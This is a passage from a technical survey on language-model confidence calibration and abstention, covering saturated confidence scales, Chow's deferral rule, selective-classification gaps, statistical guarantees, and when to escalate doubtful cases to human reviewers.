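If stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit, it will fall too little on hard questions. In every test, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but only by 3 to 26 percentage points. Such a small gap would make the slope *b* small. Differences in readiness unrelated to correctness also act as noise, which flattens the accuracy gradient. Readiness to commit can therefore explain why overconfidence grows with difficulty, but not why GPT-4o's overconfidence grew as its stated confidence fell.

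### A barely used scale

Models also use only a few of the numbers on the scale they are given. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to report their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, in 42% of its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of its answers.

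A preference for round numbers does little harm in itself, because rounding to the nearest five changes a report by at most two or three points. The concentration of reports near the top of the scale is more serious, because it brings *b* close to zero.

To test whether models adapt to the scale, Dai and Wang raised its lowest value from 0 to 60, which the prompt still defined as "no confidence". To express the same degree of confidence, a model would have had to compress its reports into the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the original scale. Simple rescaling would have reduced this to 5 points, but the actual spread was about 3. The models seem to report certain numbers near 100 out of habit, whatever those numbers mean on the scale.

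The paper recommends a scale from 0 to 20. On this scale, all the models did better on a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, though GPT-5.2's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.95. The ranking results should be treated with caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it reported 100 and 78% of the time overall, which implies about 76% for the rest of its answers. With a difference this small, its AUROC could be at most about 0.57, but the paper gives 0.79. Averaging over three question sets is unlikely to explain the gap.

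Saturated numerical reports can hide differences in confidence that a model can express in words. Uniformly high internal estimates would also make a model report 95 or 100 every time, but Kumaran's experiments with Gemma 4 provide the best evidence against that explanation. On a set of hard exam questions, Gemma 4 reported 100 for more than 98% of its answers when asked for a number. On a ten-level verbal scale, its ratings for the same questions varied and helped to predict which answers it would later withhold.

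Small models may lose information in the same way. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, individual reports hardly varied, but a question's mean confidence across seven models had a correlation of 0.50 with its difficulty. Switching from numbers to words did not help these models. Five of them had accuracies between 59% and 76% with the numerical scale, but below 5% with a ten-level verbal scale. The new prompt apparently disrupted how they answered the questions.

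### When a uniform push creates an asymmetry

The same upward push on every answer can still make the gap widen, because confidence cannot go above 100%. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a possible source of such a push in two models with 3 billion parameters. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the right one, and traced which parts of the network changed its preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

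A small *circuit*, or set of connected components, produced most of the preference. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the preference by 74–79%. The components were much the same across different question sets, and they responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was right. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the circuit may create a default bias towards high confidence.

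A neural network computes scores and then converts them into probabilities. Adding a constant to the score for "right" multiplies the odds of being right by a constant factor. The table shows what happens to an otherwise calibrated signal if that factor is nine:

| True chance of being right | Confidence after the push | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | +9 |
| 75% | 96% | +21 |
| 50% | 90% | +40 |
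| 25% | 75% | +50 |
| 10% | 50% | +40 |

Although the push is the same for every answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 9 to 50 points as confidence falls from 99% to 75%, and then narrows. Accuracy falls by 40 points between 99% and 90% confidence, an even steeper drop than GPT-4o's. A gap that widens near the top of the scale therefore does not prove that a model is worse at judging its hardest questions. This signal ranks answers perfectly by their true chance of being right, so recalibration could correct it completely.

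Zhao and colleagues reduced the push by adjusting activations in the circuit. On one set of factual questions, this cut Llama 3.2's ECE from 0.570 to 0.063, and a stronger adjustment cut it to 0.020. But the stronger adjustment also raised the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration had improved, the Brier score probably got worse because confidence had become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. So in a real model, the circuit seems to carry some useful information along with the bias.

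The proposed causes therefore lead to different patterns:

| Cause | As questions get harder | As stated confidence falls |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected gaps in knowledge | Gap widens | No widening, because the errors keep high confidence |
| Grading that rewards guessing | More doubtful answers, with no direct effect on their confidence | No direct effect |
| Preference for confident replies, or for a model's own answers | Gap widens if the push acts on the odds | Gap widens near the top of the scale, then narrows |
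| Readiness to commit | Gap widens | No widening, because of the added noise |
| Saturation | Gap widens almost point for point | Too few low reports to tell |

Only an upward shift in the odds produces both overconfidence that grows with difficulty and the steep gradient that Sun and colleagues found in GPT-4o and o1. Preference training and ownership are both plausible causes, but the experiments on them mostly report averages over all answers. Comparing base and tuned versions of the same model at each level of confidence would show whether training adds a constant upward shift or makes confidence less responsive to difficulty.

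## When distorted confidence breaks automatic abstention

If overconfidence grows as a model becomes less sure, a system that hands over its doubtful cases seems bound to fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The system defers a case when the model's confidence is below a threshold.
2. Confidence is most inflated near that threshold.
3. The inflation therefore lifts cases above the threshold that the system should have deferred.
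4. Nobody can repair this by moving the threshold.

Someone who takes inflated confidence scores at face value will keep too many bad answers, but raising the confidence threshold often corrects this. No threshold can correct scores that rank wrong answers above right ones, which can happen whether or not the gap between confidence and accuracy widens at low confidence.

### Chow's rule

The standard account of when to defer is *Chow's rule*, after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and deferral costs *d*, which covers the reviewer's time and mistakes. If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected costs are

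$$\text{answer: } 1-p, \qquad \text{defer: } d.$$

The system should answer when *p*, the probability that its answer is right, is at least 1 − *d*, where *d* is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong decision. If a wrong decision costs an insurer £200 and a review costs £40, *d* is 0.2, and the insurer should accept the system's decisions when they have at least an 80% chance of being right.

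The rule applies to an answer's true chance of being correct, but the insurer sees only the model's reported confidence. The difference affects the decision only when the two fall on opposite sides of the 80% threshold. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the model reports 75%, the model is overconfident by 15 points, but the insurer still correctly defers the answer. If the chance is 78% and the model reports 82%, the model is overconfident by only 4 points, but the insurer wrongly keeps the answer. That mistake raises the expected loss only from 0.20 to 0.22. The increase is larger when the true chance is far below the threshold and the reported confidence is above it.

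The widest gap can therefore be harmless. Suppose *d* is 0.1, so the threshold is 90%, and the signal multiplies the odds of being right by nine, as in the previous section. The gap is widest, at 50 points, for answers with a true chance of 25%, but their reported confidence is 75%, so they are still deferred. The harm comes from answers with true chances between 50% and 90%. Their gaps are smaller, but their reported confidence is 90% to 99%, so they are not deferred when they should be. Raising the threshold to about 99% gives the same decisions as Chow's rule.

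Confidence near a threshold can also be too low. On the satellite-image questions in *EarthRecord*, Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 79% of its low-confidence runs. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of 0.25, accepting those runs gives an average loss of 0.21, so a threshold that hands them over defers too much.

If accuracy rises with confidence, the best threshold is the confidence at which accuracy equals 1 − *d*. Finding it requires labelled cases near that point, but not calibrated numbers on the rest of the scale. If accuracy does not rise steadily, a single threshold may not be the best rule. In Sánchez's test, for example, Fable 5 was less accurate at 80–89% confidence than at 60–79%. If a larger sample confirmed this, the system should defer answers at 80–89% and keep those at 60–79%.

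### A threshold for GPT-4o

The line that Sun and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's answers shows what happens when someone takes stated confidence at face value. With *c* for confidence, the line is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.80 - 2.57\,(1-c).$$

A manager who sets a 90% threshold might expect at least 90% of the accepted answers to be right. According to the line, their chances of being right range from 54% to 80%. Setting the accuracy equal to 1 − *d* gives the threshold that Chow's rule requires:

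$$\tau = 1 - \frac{d - 0.20}{2.57}.$$

| Cost of deferral (*d*) | Lowest acceptable chance of being right | Threshold on GPT-4o's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 90% | None |

When deferral costs 0.25, a face-value threshold of 75% would let nearly every answer through. GPT-4o got 63% of the questions right, so accepting every answer would cost 0.37 per question, compared with 0.25 for deferring them all, and the manager would be better off without the model. A threshold of 98% turns the loss into a small gain. Even answers with full confidence have an expected cost of 0.20, so accepting one instead of deferring saves at most 0.05.

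Most of the trouble comes from overconfidence at the top of the scale. If GPT-4o's gap had stayed at 20 points at every level of confidence, there would still have been no threshold that gave a 90% chance of being right, and the threshold for a 75% chance would have been 95% instead of 98%. The widening gap accounts for those three points, which matter only if the model reports values in that range. A model that uses only multiples of five never reports a value between 95% and 100%.

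These thresholds apply to each accepted answer, but a target for the average accuracy of accepted answers is easier to meet. An average of 75% requires a mean confidence of about 98% among accepted answers, so the threshold can be lower.

The manager could also defer the fifth of the answers with the lowest confidence scores, whatever those scores are. Rescaling the scores doesn't change which answers are deferred if it keeps their order, and the cut-off can be set without labels. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, prove a bound on how far the share of answered cases can fall below its target. With 1,000 unlabelled past cases, the chance of falling more than five percentage points short is below 1%, provided that future cases resemble the past ones and no two cases have the same score.

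This policy works better when accuracy falls steeply as confidence drops. Suppose the least confident fifth of answers has a mean confidence 8 points below the overall average. On GPT-4o's line, those answers are 21 points less accurate than average, and deferring them raises the accuracy of the rest from 63% to 68%. If accuracy fell only one point per point of confidence, deferring them would raise it by only 2 points.

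But deferring a fixed share takes no account of how many answers are wrong. If the model's accuracy halves on a new batch of claims, the system still defers only a fifth of them.

### The gap to perfect selection

Once the threshold is free to move, a system's results depend only on how well the signal ranks answers, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a ranking falls short of a perfect one, which would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy *a*, perfect ranking at coverage *c* (here the share of cases answered) gives

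$$\text{perfect accuracy}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

The *selective-classification gap* is the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve at a given coverage minus the system's actual accuracy at that coverage. GLiDE, for example, is right 81.5% of the time overall, so a perfect ranking would make no errors at a coverage of 67.9%. GLiDE's actual accuracy at that coverage is 95.0%, a gap of 5 points.

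Perfect ranking would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. The gap between its accuracy and a real system's has two parts. One is *ranking error*, the accuracy lost because the confidence signal does not order answers by their true chances of being right. The other remains even when the signal orders them that way. For example, if every answer has a 70% chance of being right, no order is better than any other. Answering 70% of the cases then gives an accuracy of 70%, while perfect ranking would give 100%, so the gap is 30 points with no ranking error.

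Rabanser and Papernot then bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

$$\text{gap} \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

The Bayes term covers cases where the input does not determine the answer, and the approximation term covers errors that a more capable model would avoid. The other three terms cover ranking error, random variation from a finite test set, and the remaining error from imperfect training and changed inputs.

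The list is more useful as a checklist than as an exact account, because the terms overlap. The formal definition of the approximation term also has a flaw. If "yes" has a 10% chance of being right on every question, a classifier that always answers "yes" has a gap of 90 points at 10% coverage, but the Bayes, approximation and ranking terms add up to only 10. Defining the approximation term as the classifier's extra errors compared with the best possible classifier fixes the bound.

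Recalibration barely reduces the ranking term, because it usually keeps answers in the same order of confidence. *Temperature scaling*, the most common correction, divides a model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two options this keeps the order, but with three or more it can occasionally swap two answers. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, one question has scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their top options have probabilities of 0.58 and 0.51. Dividing the scores by three changes these to 0.41 and 0.43, which reverses the order.

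Such swaps occur only with an unusual combination of scores. In experiments with image recognition models and Google's Gemma 3 4B, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained models reduced the gap because it reordered the answers.

### Ranking among the hardest questions

Rabanser and Papernot summarise a model's performance by averaging the gap over all coverage levels, but this average also depends on accuracy. A random ranking gives an average gap of −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.35 for a model that is right half the time but only 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. Dividing the model's average gap by the value for a random ranking removes most of this effect.

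| Model and question set | Accuracy | Average gap | Average gap with random ranking | Observed as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

The larger model has a smaller gap because it makes fewer errors. By this measure, it ranks its answers no better than the smaller one does.

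Difficulty seems to matter much more. Gemma 3 4B's average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking can't produce an average gap above 0.368 at any accuracy. On the noisiest quarter, the model's confidence therefore hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, leaving at least 86% of the gap that a random ranking would leave, compared with 35% on the full set.

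That is a more serious problem for deferral than a large confidence gap, but the evidence comes from one small model. The researchers identified the noisiest quarter of questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so it may contain many faulty answer keys, which no signal could predict. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear overall effect of difficulty on ranking.

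### Signals that change the order

If a signal ranks answers badly, a system needs new information about each answer, which it can get from a second query, for example. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model its choice and used the probability of the reply "True" as a confidence signal. Phalod compared this signal with the average token probability of the chosen answer.

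| Model and question set | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, second query |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

Reordering can thus make deferral much better or much worse. At an AUROC of 0.363, a threshold would defer right answers more readily than wrong ones. The large gain for Qwen-7B started from a signal barely better than chance. On TruthfulQA, adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, without averaging over its length, often worked better than the second query and needed no extra query.

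To test whether a model's predictions could be ranked better for abstention, Rabanser and Papernot train a small network on labelled data to predict the model's errors from its internal features. If the network predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, a better ranking is possible. On CIFAR-10, an image set with ten categories, the network improved little on the model's confidence. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, it improved on ordinary confidence by a wide margin, and on temperature-scaled confidence too.

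### Questions that are uncertain for different reasons

A model's confidence can still rank its answers correctly when it is more inflated on harder questions, but the ranking can fail when the inflation differs between kinds of question. Suppose a model's answers about dates are right 70% of the time at 70% confidence, while its answers about contracts are right 50% of the time at 90% confidence. Its confidence may rank answers well within each subject, but a system that pools the two will keep the contract answers and defer the date answers, which are more often right.

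Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested whether the source of uncertainty has this effect. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several. The third leaves out a detail the model needs. The researchers applied 16 confidence signals to five models and scored each signal by how much accuracy improved when they used it to remove the least certain answers. A score of 1 means the signal did as well as a perfect ranking, and 0 means it did no better than removing answers at random.

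| Signal | Single-answer questions | Questions with several valid answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the whole answer, five models | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy, five models | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence, five models | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Stated confidence, GPT-4.1 | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.320 |

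On average, all 16 signals did worse on questions with more than one possible answer, but the direction of the error depended on the kind of question. When a question has *N* equally good answers, a model that can produce all of them may give each a probability of 1/*N*. Its reply then looks uncertain even though it is right, and repeated samples disagree for the same reason. On an ambiguous question, the model tends to use the same interpretation every time, so its reply looks certain even though it may not address what the user meant. A single threshold will therefore defer good answers to questions with several right answers and keep bad answers to ambiguous ones.

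GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions and 44 on those with several valid answers, so its scores there depend on few cases. The result for ambiguous questions rests on more data, because any direct answer to such a question counted as wrong. But the prompt told the models to provide only the answer, which discouraged them from asking what the user meant, and GPT-4.1 never asked. The study also left out reasoning models, which might notice a missing detail while working through a question.

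The remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty. A system that lacks knowledge can defer to an expert, but it should return an ambiguous question to the person who asked it. If a question has several good answers, the system may not need to defer. A single confidence score cannot distinguish these cases, even if it is well calibrated.

### Inputs that differ from the test data

A ranking that works on past data can also fail when the inputs change. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with classifiers for satellite and aerial images. They trained the classifiers on clear images, using 16 image encoders, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. When the images were clear, deferring the 10% on which a classifier was least confident improved accuracy on the rest, but the improvement fell towards zero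 as the images got worse. For a few encoders it dropped slightly below zero, which means the classifiers were right more often on the deferred images than on the rest.

Part of this is arithmetic, not a failure of the ranking. When most answers are wrong, removing a tenth of the answers cannot help much, even with a perfect ranking. For cloud, the table separates this limit from any loss in ranking quality, again using the average gap that a random ranking would leave.

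| Cloud | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from deferring 10% (points) | Average gap | Average gap with random ranking | Observed as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Level 3 | 34% | 4 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Level 5 | 15% | 2 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

The shares are approximate because the figures for random ranking use accuracy averaged over encoders and image sets, but they still show that ranking by confidence got worse. At the highest level, confidence left about 71% of the gap that random ranking would leave, up from 26% on clear images.

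Recalibration on old data did not help. For the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, temperature scaling fitted only on clear images changed the expected calibration error at cloud level 3 from 0.400 to 0.403. Deferring a fixed share of images would not be enough either. At 34% accuracy, even a perfect ranking that deferred a fifth of the images would leave 57% of the remaining answers wrong.

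The models were image classifiers with simulated damage, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. Lehmann and colleagues suggest, but did not test, basing abstention on signals other than confidence, such as how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Several methods choose the threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers provably stays below a limit. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a simple version. The user picks a maximum error rate *α*, a tolerated chance of failure *δ*, and a list of *K* candidate thresholds. For each candidate, the method counts the accepted answers and the errors among them in a labelled set, and then calculates an upper confidence limit for the true error rate.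 One formula for this limit, with *n* accepted answers, is

$$\text{limit} = \frac{\text{errors}}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The method picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the limit at or below *α*. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

With a maximum error rate of 10%, a 5% chance of failure and 20 candidate thresholds, a threshold that accepts 500 labelled answers with 40 errors has an observed error rate of 8%. The formula gives an upper limit on the true error rate of nearly 16%, and an exact calculation gives about 12%, so the threshold fails either way. With no errors at all, certifying the 10% target takes 300 accepted answers using the formula and 57 using the exact method.

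Inflated confidence does no harm here, because the method uses confidence scores only to rank the answers. If GPT-4o's answers followed the fitted line, the method would almost certainly find no threshold for a 10% error rate, and the system would defer everything, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't mislead anyone.

Dividing *δ* among the candidate thresholds is essential, because trying more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one will look safe by chance. The paper's theorem includes this step and requires the user to fix the candidates in advance. Its pseudo-code omits both, so a developer who copies it loses the theorem's guarantee.

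Even when someone applies the method correctly, the guarantee covers only the average over accepted answers. Suppose a threshold accepts 900 easy cases with an error rate of 2% and 100 hard cases with an error rate of 50%. The overall error rate is 6.8%, which the exact method would certify as within a 10% limit, even though half of the accepted answers to hard cases are wrong. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. If hard cases rise from 100 to 300 in every 1,000 accepted, the overall error rate rises to 16.4%, even if the model's error rate on each kind of case stays the same.

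If the system can identify hard cases in advance, for instance by subject or document type, it can certify a separate threshold for each group. Each group then needs enough labelled cases of its own. The method may find no safe threshold for the hardest group, and the system should then defer every case in it.

### Confidence that is itself unreliable

Often nobody has labelled the groups. Fisch and colleagues propose a second model, a *selector*, that learns to spot cases where the main model's confidence is likely to be wrong. In their simplest example, a model's risk estimates are exactly right for one group of inputs and too low by a fixed amount for another. The estimates are miscalibrated overall, but accepting only the first group makes them perfectly calibrated without correcting the model.

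The selector is a small network whose inputs include the model's confidence, its predicted category and several measures of how unusual the case is compared with the training data. To prepare it for unfamiliar conditions, the researchers trained it on altered versions of known data. They then tested it on new kinds of alteration and on 1,337 lung scans from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Averaged over coverage levels, the selector cut calibration error among accepted cases by 18–25% relative to standard methods such as keeping the most confident predictions. The improvement was clearest on ordinary images, where the artificial alterations probably imitated the test conditions better than they did for the scans.

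This kind of abstention has a different purpose from Chow's rule. A system that keeps only near-certain predictions would withhold an estimate that a patient has a 30% risk of cancer. The selector keeps the estimate if it is reliable, because a doctor can act on a known risk. A deferral system could first remove cases whose confidence is unreliable and then apply Chow's rule to the rest.

Fisch and colleagues tested only image classifiers and a model for lung scans. Their selector also needs some visible sign that a case is different. A language model's self-consistent error on an ordinary-looking question might give no such sign, and the selector would then accept the wrong answer.

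## Escalating doubtful work to people

Chow's rule compares a model's chance of being right with a fixed cost of deferral, but that cost depends on how well the recipient handles the case. The insurer's 80% threshold, based on £200 for a wrong decision and £40 for a review, is correct only if the reviewer never makes mistakes. If the reviewer gets only 60% of the claims right, a review costs £120 on average, £40 for the time and £80 for the mistakes. The insurer should then hand over only claims that the model has less than a 40% chance of getting right.

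### Comparing two accuracies

Let *p* be the model's chance of being right on a particular case and *q* the recipient's chance on the same case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if consulting an expert costs nothing, a system makes the fewest errors by deferring whenever *q* is at least as high as *p*. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a cost *k* for consulting the second decision-maker, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The best rule is then

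$$\text{defer if } q - p > k.$$

They derived it for *cascades*, in which a cheap model answers first and a more expensive model takes some of the cases, but the arithmetic is the same when a person takes those cases instead. In the insurer's case, *k* is 0.2, so a review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than 20 percentage points.

A threshold on the model's confidence uses only *p*. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that it can do as well as the full rule if *p* and *p* − *q* rank cases in the same order. This is true if the recipient is equally accurate on every case, or if the recipient does worse on the model's harder cases but the recipient's accuracy falls more slowly than the model's.

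Here is an invented set of claims for which the condition fails:

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Model right | Reviewer right | Gain from review (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 95% | 97% | +2 |
| Storm damage | 20% | 70% | 95% | +25 |
| Disputed liability | 20% | 50% | 45% | −5 |

Without review, the model gets 81% of decisions right. If staff have time to review a fifth of the claims, a confidence threshold sends them the liability disputes, and accuracy falls to 80%. Sending them the storm damage claims instead would raise accuracy to 86%. This happens even if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the threshold doesn't account for which claims the reviewers judge well.

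A threshold can also waste reviewers' time on cases nobody can settle. If a file lacks the only photograph of the damage, the model's confidence should be low, but a reviewer with the same file will do no better. A reviewer who can phone the claimant, however, can get information the model lacks, and may be worth consulting even when the model is fairly sure.

To apply the full rule, a system has to estimate *q* from records of reviewers' decisions on past cases with known answers. Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small additional model to predict which of the two decision-makers will be right, without changing either. In one version, the training target is +1 if only the second was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. Such models clearly beat confidence thresholds when the second decision-maker was a specialist, the labels were noisy, or the inputs had changed since training.

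Mozannar and Sontag instead train the classifier itself, with "defer" as an extra output alongside the possible answers. For a case with correct answer *y*, the training loss is

$$-\log s_y - [\text{expert right}]\,\log s_{\text{defer}},$$

where the outputs *s* add up to 1 and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when the best answer's output is *p*/(1 + *q*) and the output for "defer" is *q*/(1 + *q*), so choosing the larger one compares *p* with *q*. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the expert 80%, the outputs are 0.33 and 0.44, and the system defers.

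Training the two decisions together also lets a simple classifier focus on cases the expert handles badly. Most companies that use a language model cannot retrain it this way, so a second model that predicts whether the language model or the expert will be right is usually more practical.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares error and labour costs for language-model agents. It finds that overconfident models acted on predictions they should have handed over, while underconfident models escalated decisions they could have handled.

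### How people do on a model's doubtful questions

The second experiment by Sun and colleagues shows whether people do better than models on the questions that a confidence threshold would send to people. The main analysis covers 1,161 people, who each answered ten of the yes/no reasoning questions, stated their confidence and then could revise both. A control group received no new information. A second group saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, chosen at random for each question, and a third group also saw that model's stated confidence.

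Before seeing any model's answer, people were right on 60% of the questions where the model's confidence was 90% or lower, compared with 51% for the models. Where the model's confidence was above 90%, people were right on 65% and the models on 78%. A system that used the person's answer when the model's confidence was 90% or lower, and the model's answer otherwise, would be right 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the models alone and 63% for people alone. Each question passed to a person would raise the chance of a right answer by 9 or 10 percentage points, so escalation would save money if a person's time on a question cost less than about a tenth as much as an error, but it costs the insurer more than that.

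A simple threshold suits these questions because a model's confidence was almost unrelated to whether people were right (a correlation of 0.03). People's accuracy was therefore nearly the same on all the questions, which a good threshold requires.

People and models were also unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their confidence. This favours dividing the work between them. If both were unsure about the same questions, a confidence threshold would send people the questions they found hardest. When both were unsure, people were right 54% of the time, only 4 points more than the models. Models could also help people, since they were right on 66% of the questions that people were unsure about.

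The correlation between people's and models' confidence probably understates how much they struggle with the same questions, because random error in both sets of reports pulls it towards zero. The correlation between their correctness was higher, at 0.18.

### What the model's answer does to a reviewer

Reviewers often see the model's answer along with the case. In the experiment, seeing the answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 points over the control group, and seeing both the answer and the model's confidence raised it by 7 points. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 and 7.6 points respectively. Those who saw both were 85% confident and 70% right, about as accurate as the models alone.

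The gain in accuracy came from answers the model gave with more than 90% confidence. Answers given with 80–90% confidence did not make people more accurate, and they increased overconfidence by 13 points, or by 16 points if people also saw the model's confidence. The next table also splits the cases by whether the person's initial confidence was above or below the median. In the last two columns, the first figure is for people who saw only the answer and the second is for those who also saw the model's confidence.

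| Model's confidence | Person's initial confidence | Person right at first | Model right | Change in person's accuracy (points) | Change in person's overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | Low | 54.5% | 76.5% | +15.1 / +21.2 | +0.6 / +8.5 |
| Above 90% | High | 74.5% | 79.8% | +5.1 / +5.6 | −2.0 / +0.5 |
| 90% or lower | Low | 54.3% | 50.1% | −3.8 / −2.5 | +18.8 / +22.9 |
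| 90% or lower | High | 67.7% | 51.8% | −4.9 / −3.9 | +7.1 / +4.7 |

When both the person and the model were unsure, seeing the model's answer made people no more accurate and far more overconfident. Most of the rise in overconfidence occurred even when people saw only a "yes" or "no", so hiding the model's inflated percentage would not prevent it. Asking reviewers to decide first may not be enough, because the participants had given their own answers first and still changed their minds. A safer design would withhold the model's answer in the cases it escalates for low confidence.

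The participants were volunteers recruited online to answer general questions. Professional reviewers who know their subject may be harder to sway, since participants who started out highly confident gained much less confidence from the model's answers than those who were unsure.

### Readers who decide for themselves

Many products don't route doubtful answers to a reviewer, so readers must decide for themselves whether to check them. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested how an answer's wording affects that decision. The study recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who did the task in that language and in English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.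 The answer itself was hidden, so they could judge only the wording.

The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on MMLU exam questions when it used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure". They multiplied the two rates to estimate how often a reader would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
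| Strongly worded answers from GPT-4o that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row is a projection, because the two rates come from different questions. It also covers only strongly worded answers, which are more common in some languages than in others.

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers. The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that it conveys less doubt. A model that hedges when it is unsure will therefore prompt different amounts of checking in different languages. People also tended to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, and most of the unhedged errors that Sadi and colleagues found were plain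 statements.

### Coding agents that assess their own work

Reviewing a long piece of work takes more time than checking a single answer, so knowing which pieces are likely to be wrong helps more. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether coding agents can provide this information. They gave agents built on each of three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software. On average, each task required changes to 107 lines across four files.

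For each task, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished code. In a second version of the final review, the agent had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
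| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average prediction was at least 20 points too high, but the weak ranking is a more serious problem for escalation. Only one of the 95% intervals the paper gives for AUROC is entirely above 0.5, and it is for Claude Opus 4.5 after looking for bugs.

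All three models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly better when they made estimates before the work than when they did ordinary reviews of the finished code, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the reviewing agent more confident. In one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the work depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the code, but the code failed.

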